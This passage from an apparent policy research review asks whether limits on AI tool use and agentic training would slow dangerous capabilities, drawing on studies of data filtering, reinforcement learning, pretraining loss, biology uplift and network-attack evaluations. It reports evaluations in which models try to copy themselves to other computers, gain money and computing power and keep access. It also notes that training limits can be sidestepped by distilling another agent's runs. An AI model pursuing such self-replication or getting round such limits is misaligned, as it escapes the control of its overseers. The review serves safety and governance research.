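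Still, 300 million tokens is little compared with the 550 billion used to train each model, and O'Brien and colleagues say that it is not a very large amount. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, or roughly 47 billion tokens if those documents were average in length. The fine-tuning therefore supplied less than 1% as much text as the filter had removed, although much of the removed text was probably harmless. The experiment sets a minimum for how much fine-tuning recovery takes, but the full amount could be far higher.

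Putting the missing information in the prompt closed the gap much more easily. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Filtering had removed facts while leaving the ability to read and use them intact. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore lack only the information that is hard to find.

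In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. To measure recovery, they fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much text the largest models needed.

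| How the model lost its medical ability | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after pretraining | 1 |
| Removing whole documents before pretraining | 1.5 |
| Leaving medical tokens readable but not training the model to predict them | 3 |
| Hiding individual medical tokens | 13 |

The unlearned model recovered fastest, although before this fine-tuning it was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models and so seemed to have lost the most. Ranking the models by their scores before fine-tuning would have put them in the wrong order.

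Removing whole documents gave a much smaller advantage in Rathi and Radford's study than in O'Brien and colleagues' study. The studies differ in subject, model size, type of test and the safeguard used for comparison, so neither ratio should be treated as a general rule. The advantage may depend heavily on how thorough the filter is. Hiding individual tokens left Rathi and Radford's largest model no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30.

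### Recovery cost as a measure

These results suggest a more informative measure than a single test score:

recovery cost = training needed to close the gap ÷ training needed to acquire the ability in the first place.

A value near 0 means the ability was hidden, and a value near 1 means the model had not yet acquired it. A password-locked model that recovers after one example has a value very close to 0. Values in between are likely when a model already has some of the skills a task requires.

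Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a more formal way to separate eliciting an ability from teaching one. They measure how much useful information a model takes in during fine-tuning. If a model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, that answer costs −log₂ *p* bits. A certain answer costs nothing, and a blind guess among four options costs 2 bits. The information absorbed from *n* examples is

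(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the average cost of new examples once training is over.

In a made-up example, two models start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and finish at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first stays at 2 bits for 10 examples and then drops to 0.1, so it has absorbed 10 × 1.9 = 19 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples. Its loss averages 0.95 bits above its final level, so it has absorbed 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to learn 50 times as much.

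Memorising the training answers adds nothing to the total unless it also helps with new questions. If the answers are random, the measure is about zero.

In experiments previewed in the paper, the researchers trained only a small number of weights and looked for the point at which this began to work worse than training the whole model. That point came at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for abilities the model already had, and at more than 1 bit for new ones. When the researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand, the information it needed for a task using that skill fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure reflects what a model already knows. But the measure also depends on the training procedure, so comparisons are fair only when the procedure is the same. Donoway and colleagues have so far worked it out only for supervised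 fine-tuning.

The simpler ratio is also hard to calculate for a leading model, because nobody knows how much of its pretraining went into a particular ability. Evaluators can partly address this by giving the same examples to a model known to lack the ability. If both models improve equally fast, the examples are probably teaching the ability rather than uncovering it. Taylor and colleagues' evaluators made a comparison like this with a small trusted model, which gained 10 points on one set of reasoning questions from a single example.

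Evaluators should also say whether their estimate of the cost of restoring an ability includes the data. A few thousand extra steps of fine-tuning cost little once a team has suitable data, but the data can be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the biology questions and text they used, together with related material in other fields.

Recovery after little training is stronger evidence that an ability is easy to restore than slow or failed recovery is that it is hard to restore. A better method might succeed where 10,000 steps of training failed, as fine-tuning did where reinforcement learning had not worked. Recovery may also get easier as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models recovered with less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, so an estimate from a small model could make a large one look safer than it is.

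Restoring an ability the model had before a run-time limit requires no further training, because returning the tools is enough. Measuring how much training it takes to restore an ability could also help lawmakers decide what counts as "easily" modified under the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A regulator might, for example, count any ability that takes less than 1% of the original training to restore.

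Training limits are harder to judge. Researchers would need to take a model that had never practised with tools and measure how much practice it needed to catch up with one that had.

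## Whether acting with tools during training creates new ability

Restricting tool use during training slows the growth of capability only if practice with tools would have given the model new abilities. Practice might instead make the model more reliable at things it can already do. A model trained under the restriction would then still have those abilities, and repeated attempts, better prompts or a little practice later would bring them out. If practice does create abilities, the restricted model lacks them until someone lets it practice.

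*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers have moved planning, tool use and note-keeping from the scaffold into the model, mainly through reinforcement learning. One reason is that written records of people carrying out long tasks step by step are too expensive to collect in quantity, whereas a model that practises needs only a task and a way to score the result. A ban on practice would make developers rely more on such records.

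### Eliciting an ability and creating one

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the type of training alone doesn't determine whether it elicits an ability the model already has or creates a new one. People often assume that imitation does the first and reinforcement learning the second. Li and Liu base the distinction on a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited number of attempts and a limited amount of search. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set. The definition needs these limits because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so hardly anything is strictly impossible for it.

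Much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models rewards good answers while penalising the model for drifting away from the base model. Suppose the base model gives an answer with probability *p*, the answer earns a reward *R*, and the penalty has weight *β*. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each answer a new probability proportional to

*p* × e^(*R*/*β*).

For two answers *a* and *b*, the new odds are therefore

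(*p*ₐ/*p*_b) × e^((*R*ₐ − *R*_b)/*β*).

Suppose the base model uses a correct method 0.1% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time. If the correct method earns 1 more point of reward and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds of using the correct method rather than the wrong one rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, from 1:900 to about 24:1. On a test that allows one attempt per question, this would look like a sudden new skill, although the base model already used the method once in a thousand tries.

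If the correct method starts at a probability of 10^−12, the same reward raises its odds to only about 1 to 40 million, so the model would still almost never use it. A larger reward or a smaller penalty could in theory raise the odds further, but the model would need about a trillion attempts to produce the first correct answer for the developer to reward.

Tools and feedback can help a model learn behaviours that require a series of unlikely steps. In a hypothetical six-step task, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time would succeed about once in a million attempts. If it gets feedback after each step, it can learn the first in a few dozen attempts, then the second, and so on. Li and Liu count this as creating new ability, and credit it to the search, feedback and tools that change how attempts unfold rather than to the reward alone. On their account, banning practice with tools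 removes one of the main ways training creates ability.

Li and Liu offer an argument and a vocabulary but no experiments, and they acknowledge that no single measurement defines the accessible support. It depends on how many attempts a tester makes. If a behaviour appears once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 10,000 can reach it, but one who makes 50 probably can't.

### The dispute over reasoning without tools

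Researchers first argued about this over mathematics and programming problems that a model answers in one go, without tools. They compare models by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* recorded attempts, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*.

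For example, suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 64 runs. Its pass@1 is 2/64, or about 3%. Its pass@32 is the chance that a random half of the runs includes at least one success. The chance of missing both successes is 32/64 × 31/63, or about 25%, so pass@32 is about 75%. If training raises pass@1 but the base model catches up when *k* is large, the training has probably improved reliability without widening the range of problems the model can solve.

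Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models, given enough attempts, caught up with versions of themselves trained with reinforcement learning. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on. The base models already produced the trained models' lines of reasoning some of the time. Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model trains on the answers of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

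Several replies dispute that this limit is general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base if the problems follow a suitable curriculum. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate and cites one group that found ability expanded after unusually long training and another that attributed the gains to new combinations of old skills. Such combinations are hard to classify because a model may have both skills and still almost never combine them unaided.

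*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines most closely what training changes within an answer. The researchers tested a base model with 4 billion parameters and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% on its own.

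This looks like elicitation, since the base model wrote 96% of each successful answer, but it did not make the crucial choices by itself. When the researchers used the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement, pass@1 reached only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. A sampling method that favours whatever the base model already finds likely did not consistently improve results on AIME. This is compatible with Li and Liu's formula, because such a method strengthens common mistakes along with correct answers, while a reward strengthens only correct ones.

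Zhang and colleagues also found a drawback like the one Yue and colleagues had described. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the fully trained model solved 61.4%. Training had made the model's answers more accurate on average but less varied.

A good deal of the ability to reason in writing seems to be present before reinforcement learning begins, so a ban on that training would leave much of it in place. The result may not carry over to agents, because an agent has to use new information it receives partway through a task, whereas a model that answers in one go works only with what it already contains.

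### An experiment with chained searches

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether the pattern holds when a model can search. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters three sets of 100 problems. The first set was mathematics, with no tool. The second asked for comparisons that require two separate searches. The third required chained searches, where the first result supplies the subject of the second. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director must find out who directed the film before it can look up the nationality, so repeating a single search is not enough.

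For each question, the search tool returned paragraphs from a collection of ten, two of which were relevant. The researchers trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on 200 search questions, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained another copy to imitate 200 worked examples built from the same questions. Neither copy was trained on mathematics. Each model then attempted every problem 64 times, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. The table shows how many of the 100 problems each model solved at least once.

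| Problems | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | Gained 3, lost 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | Gained 5, lost 1 |
| Chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | Gained 5, lost 1 |

On chained searches, the base model succeeded 36% of the time with one attempt, compared with 34% after reinforcement learning. The trained model matched the base model at about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Yue and colleagues found the reverse. Zhai and colleagues conclude that practice with tools extended what the agent could do.

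The numbers are too small to be sure. If a problem were equally likely to switch in either direction, six switches would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. Pooling the two sets of search problems gives 10 gained and 2 lost, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But the imitation model came out five problems ahead in mathematics without practising any, which is a reason for some caution. The researchers trained each model only once, and the score on chained searches rose from 78 to 81 during the last 150 of 1,000 training steps. If they had stopped 150 steps earlier, the lead over the base model would have been a single problem.

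Sixty-four failures also do not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row, and one that succeeds on 4.6% still has a 5% chance. The base model might therefore have solved the five problems gained if it had been given a few hundred attempts.

Zhai and colleagues' explanation supports the same conclusion. They describe the training as reweighting strategies that the base model already had. The base model might well have written the trained model's search queries, but it was less likely to have written the trained model's reasoning about the results. On the five new problems, the base model usually found the right first paragraph, then repeated its question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. The trained model more often copied the right name into its next search. By Li and Liu's definition,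 this change counts as creation for someone limited to 64 attempts and may count as elicitation for someone allowed 1,000.

The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence and bears more directly on training limits. On chained searches, the model solved nine problems after reinforcement learning that it did not solve after imitation, and the reverse was true of only one problem. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Imitation left the model worse than before training and made its searches far more uniform, with about 15 different sequences of queries per problem instead of 40.

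The gap in this experiment may overstate how much ability a ban on practice would prevent, because a developer could still train the model on examples, and better examples might have closed the gap. The researchers built their stilted examples from a template that searched for the exact titles of the relevant paragraphs, which an agent facing a new question would not have. Li and Liu warn against drawing general conclusions about imitation without considering where the examples come from.

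### Banning a tool during training

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) came closer to testing an actual training limit in *Diversity Over Frequency*. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about photographs and can zoom in on parts of them. The 1,200 training questions were about how objects are arranged in space, such as which of two things a person is facing. One copy could zoom freely, while another could not zoom at any point in training or testing.

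The unrestricted copy gradually gave up the tool. At first it zoomed in about 20% of its attempts, and by the end in about 2%. It nevertheless finished with an accuracy of 59.2%, against 58.1% for the copy under the ban. Kim and colleagues suggest that early practice with the tool works like scaffolding on a building, which supports the work while it goes up and then comes down. (This is a different sense from the scaffold that runs an agent.)

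The gap of 1.1 percentage points is somewhere between one and three standard errors, depending on how much a copy's answers to the same question vary. Each copy answered 5,250 questions eight times. The standard error of the gap would be about 1 point if a copy's eight answers to a question were always all right or all wrong, and about 0.3 points if all 42,000 answers were independent. Neither figure includes chance differences between training runs, and Kim and colleagues report no repeat runs. An automatic judge also read the answers and disagreed with human checkers on 4.4% of a sample, but such errors would bias the comparison only if they favoured one copy.

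A second pair of runs gives firmer evidence. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's attempts repetitive, so the researchers added a training term that encouraged variety whenever it fell too low. With this change, accuracy rose to 62.9% when the tool was available and was 57.8% under the ban. The gap of 5.1 points is about five times the larger standard error.

| Training | Attempts that zoomed, at the start and end | Accuracy |
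|---|---|---|
| Tool available | 20%, then 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | None | 58.1% |
| Reward for using the tool | 20%, then 100% | 59.9% |
| Tool available, variety encouraged | 20%, then 3% | 62.9% |
| Tool banned, variety encouraged | None | 57.8% |

Rewarding the agent for zooming made it zoom every time but hardly improved its accuracy, because it kept looking at the same parts of the picture. Varied practice early in training did improve accuracy. Encouraging variety for only the first 60 steps produced an accuracy of 62.5%, nearly the full benefit.

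The ban also applied during testing, so some of the difference could come from zooming on the test itself. That could explain the entire 1.1-point gap, but it could not easily explain the 5.1-point gap if the agent used zoom in only about 3% of its attempts, since turning all of those from wrong to right would add only about 3 points. Mini-o3 had already learned to zoom before the experiment began, so the ban removed only its later practice and probably lowered its scores less than it otherwise would have.

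The experiment suggests that banning tools during training can leave a model less able even at work it ends up doing without them. Giving the tool back at run time would probably not make up the difference, since the better agent hardly used it. A short period of practice with the tool might, but Kim and colleagues did not test this, so how much practice recovery would take is unknown. The training runs lasted only about 100 steps, though, so a developer could repeat one soon after a ban ended.

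### What agents learn from practice

Zhu and colleagues followed up the work on chained searches by testing models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on a wider range of tasks. Their agents wrote programs and revised them after seeing test results, called software tools, queried databases and found their way across a grid with holes in it. The trained agents kept outperforming their base models as the number of attempts rose to 128, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke.

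The trained 4-billion-parameter model did better than the base model after a mistake, but not at every step. When the researchers put both models in the same situation and compared their next moves, the trained one did better in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of the grid situations. After a deliberately planted mistake, it made the better move in about two-thirds of cases. It then finished the programming task 39% of the time, against 23% for the base model.

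Recovering from mistakes takes extra turns, so the benefit of practice almost disappears when the model has few turns. The next table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates with eight attempts per problem.

| Task (full turn limit) | Base, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
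| Software tools (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |
| Grid (70) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |

An evaluator who allowed only a quarter of the turns would conclude that the training had achieved nothing. A run-time limit can therefore hide the ability that a model gains from practice during training, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a training limit is working.

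Limiting the length of some practice runs did no harm. Zhu and colleagues randomly varied the turn limit during training, from a tenth of the full allowance to all of it, and the programming agent scored 38.1% with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them. But some practice runs were still full length, so this doesn't show what would happen if a law or a developer banned long tasks altogether.

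Better recovery from mistakes makes an agent more reliable, but over a long task there is no clear distinction between reliability and ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes a mistake on 10% of its steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Training then teaches it to correct four out of five mistakes, so that only 2% of steps leave an uncorrected one. On a task of 20 steps, its success rate rises from 12% to 67%. Given a few dozen attempts, the untrained agent would almost certainly succeed at least once, so the training would count as elicitation.

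On a task of 200 steps, the untrained agent succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts and the trained one about once in 57. Retrying is not a realistic way to get the untrained agent to succeed, so for practical purposes the same training creates a new ability here. Measurements on command-line tasks are consistent with this. Most of the trained agent's individual actions were within the range of what the base model would do, but the base model was extremely unlikely to produce a complete successful run word for word. Comparing exact wording exaggerates the difference, since a run could succeed with many different wordings.

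A training limit would therefore do most to slow abilities that require long chains of action, such as breaking into a company's network in dozens of steps, and less to slow the abilities needed for each step.

### Larger models, and learning from another agent's practice

All the agents described so far are small by current standards. Yu, Peng and colleagues (*OpenForge RL*, 2026) trained a larger one, with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. It did office tasks such as reading email and updating help-desk tickets. The researchers first trained it to imitate 892 successful runs, most or all of them by a stronger model, and then used reinforcement learning on 343 tasks.

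In a simple scaffold, the reinforcement learning mostly made the agent more reliable. The share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 22% to 32%, while the share it completed at least once rose only from 52% to 56%. In Codex, a much more elaborate scaffold, the share completed at least once rose from 35% to 52%. The agent seems to have learned to use a scaffold it had handled badly before. But three attempts per task are far too few to establish what it could not do before the training.

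Yu and colleagues compared 100 runs from before the reinforcement learning with 100 from after it. After training, the agent checked its own work more often, used more of the tools that each task called for, and relied less on a general-purpose command line, which fell from 23% of its tool calls to 14%. It also recovered from errors more often, but this remained its weakest skill, and the researchers suspect that reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to teach it.

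The imitation stage alone produced large gains. In Codex, it raised the share of tasks completed at least once from 19% to 35%. Training on template-built examples had made the search agent worse, but training on a capable agent's runs made this one much better. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation. A developer barred from letting its own model practise could therefore get around the limit by training it on records of another agent that did. Such a ban would slow a developer less if capable agents were available to copy, and it would slow the strongest developers most, because they have no better agent to learn from.

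How much it would slow them is unknown, because none of these experiments involved a leading model. The practice also took little computing power. The search agent trained for about 55 hours on a single chip, and a developer could make up for a ban on that much practice within days. Companies that devote a large part of their computing power to reinforcement learning would have far more to make up.

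## Whether dangerous skills grow in systems that do not act

Suppose every developer stopped training models to use tools and running them as agents, but kept training bigger models to predict text. Abilities that rely mainly on knowledge would probably keep growing, because models gain knowledge from the text they are trained on. Abilities that require many steps, each depending on the result of the last, would probably grow more slowly. Nobody has run this experiment, so the evidence comes from models whose training differed in other ways.

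### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words, notes the probability it gives to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token in the test text. If the *N* correct tokens get probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, the loss is

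−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

For example, a model that gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 has a loss of about 0.77. Raising *e* to that power gives its perplexity, about 2.2, which represents the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens, so lower numbers are better.

Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A ban on agents or on practice with tools would therefore not interrupt the learning that a falling loss reflects.

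OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the main source of AI progress is training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness the intelligence this produces. If he is right, limits on autonomy do not restrict the main source of capability. A developer that obeyed them would accumulate a post-training overhang, meaning latent capability that later practice could release.

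Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On Raschka's definition, the probability a model typically gives the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterwards.

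The size of the change is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates a speed-up of 4 to 10 times, depending on how it fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a suspicion that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

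Even a real acceleration might not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. In that case, the acceleration shows OpenAI catching up. If the acceleration is real and lasts, the part of AI progress that restrictions on autonomy cannot slow has become much faster.

So far, broader measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll reports METR researchers' tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use a long run of output tokens. Improving that skill can raise test scores while barely changing loss.

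### What prediction leaves out

Kaplan replied to Pachocki that loss misses much of what makes models capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this reply, comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are ordinary chat models.

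| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

On the index, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 predicted text noticeably better than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a minimum for its capability but not a maximum.

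OpenAI's longer record fits this. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI's scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

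Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress happens without better prediction. It uses 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each one's index score from its base model's loss and its release date. Between two models whose base models had the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. That is about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall.

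We can't tell from these data whether the other half would remain if practice were banned, because all 19 models had practised reasoning. Reinforcement learning may also achieve more with a better base model, in which case we can't simply add the two contributions together.

Kaplan's evidence means that limiting training could prevent much of the growth in capability, provided the limit covered the right training. But reinforcement learning does not have to involve acting. A model can practise on mathematics problems without tools, and a ban on tool use would not stop this. The figures for o1 and o3 separate what the models learned through prediction from what they learned later, but they do not show how much of the later learning needed tools.

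Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures of progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, kept rising at a steady rate. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. The result suggests that ability in a setting with few attempts and no tools can keep growing at its old pace while the skills developers train for grow faster. It does not show how AI would progress without agents, because developers had trained many of these models to use tools.

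### Scientific advice

Biology and chemistry give better evidence of dangerous ability in systems that only write. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. Experts, most with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best scored up to about 61% in biology, which is 60% higher than the experts' score.

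Models also learned to help when an experiment goes wrong. On AISI's troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44%. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and the best model later scored over 80%. In mid-2025, models overtook experts on questions that included photographs, for example of bacterial colonies in a dish.

Models passed the experts on biology questions and troubleshooting before reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and so before developers were using reinforcement learning heavily to teach reasoning or tool use. Prediction and ordinary fine-tuning were apparently enough. The later gains are harder to interpret, because a model that answers without acting may still have become better at answering through practice at reasoning or acting.

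AISI also had models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and scored them from 1 to 10. Any protocol scoring below 5 lacked an essential component. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and laboratory work confirmed that selected ones could succeed. In a separate study, people without scientific training tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who used only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the other group would have.

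In these cases the user acts on the system's answer, and a sandbox or an approval rule does not prevent that. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, addresses this danger more directly.

A newer trial suggests that the written help models give kept improving. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of the model of that name, people writing virology protocols with the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.5 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for people with only the internet. However, experts found that Mythos Preview over-engineered its plans and was poor at telling feasible ones from infeasible ones. That judgement may be hard to learn from published papers, which mostly describe experiments that worked.

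Designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, requires more than advice, because the designer has to choose DNA fragments, fetch their sequences from databases, join them in the right order and produce a correctly formatted file. AISI gave models web search and specialised biology software for this task. The easier version supplied the database keys, while the harder one told the model to retrieve the fragments for a virus without naming them. Models learned to find the sequences even from the vaguer instructions, but they struggled to complete a whole design, for instance because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

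So the same generation of models that beat experts at answering questions could not reliably finish a task that required a series of correct steps. Without tools, a model could not even have fetched the sequences. These results cover models released up to October 2025. Agents have since become much better at long computer tasks, so newer models may no longer fail in this way.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

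Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, gained its dangerous security skill from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The article reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) doubts that the ability was a by-product. It suspects that the gains came mainly from explicit and serious reinforcement learning, and less from larger-scale pretraining or a research breakthrough. Outsiders can't settle this without Anthropic's training records. But in both explanations the model practised, and in Anthropic's the practice included working autonomously.

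General programming practice could plausibly teach a model to hack. A coding agent reads unfamiliar software, runs it, studies the error message, guesses at the cause and tries a change. Attackers do the same, but they want the program to fail in a way they can exploit. Skill at keeping track of this process should transfer from coding to hacking even if no training task involves an attack.

Mythos Preview's distinctive strength also fits this explanation. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. AISI found a similar strength in simulated attacks that require sustained planning. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, and was the first model to complete a second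 attack, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were undefended, and the model already had access when it started.

A rough comparison of OpenAI's models suggests that GPT-5.5 is far better at hacking than earlier models, even though its base model predicts code only about as well as one from a year earlier. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing similar losses for GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and GPT-5.5, from 2026. Yet GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In an earlier nine-stage exercise, AISI had found that models released up to October 2025 rarely completed even the second or third stage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also notes the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

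This comparison involves one developer and one small sample of code, and GPT-5.5 may have benefited from a larger running budget. Pretraining probably still contributed to Mythos Preview's abilities, since the model had to learn about operating systems and programming languages somewhere. Its high price also suggests that it is a larger network than its predecessors.

On balance, general training in agentic coding explains Mythos Preview's dangerous abilities better than growth in a passive predictor does, so the case is weak evidence that such abilities grow without agency. It is much better evidence that they can grow without anyone intending it. If DeepLearning.AI's account is right, a ban on hacking practice would have changed little. An effective limit on training would have had to cover ordinary programming agents, which are among the most valuable products AI companies sell.

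### Which skills depend on acting

The table sorts dangerous skills by what they require. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence above, and the last column assumes that developers keep improving both pretraining and the practice models get in reasoning without tools.

| Skill | Knowledge | Long sequences of action | Feedback from the world | Likely growth if models never practise acting |
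|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering expert biology questions | High | None | None | Continues |
| Troubleshooting an experiment | High | Low, as a person does the work | Some, passed on by the person | Continues |
| Designing a plasmid | High | Medium | Some, from databases and software | Slows |
| Finding a software flaw | High | Medium | High, from running the code | Slows |
| Attacking a network | Medium | High | High | Slows greatly |
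| Copying itself to other computers | Medium | High | High | Slows greatly |

Finding software flaws is the hardest skill to classify because only part of it requires acting. A model can spot some flaws just by reading code, but confirming a suspected flaw usually means running the program, and exploiting it may take many attempts. A model with no practice in acting might still produce a long list of suspected flaws for a skilled person to test.

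AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to set up copies of itself on other computers, show that a skill can be uneven. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 simplified tasks, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to those machines, which are later steps that depend on the earlier ones.

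How easily models get feedback also affects how much practice a training limit could take away. A program can show within seconds whether an attack worked, so developers can simulate a very large number of attempts. A biology experiment may take days and needs equipment and staff. Models have therefore had far less chance to learn biology by doing it, and a limit imposed today would remove much more practice in hacking than in laboratory work. That would change if developers connected models to automated laboratories and trained them on the results.

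## Whether limits slow the developers themselves

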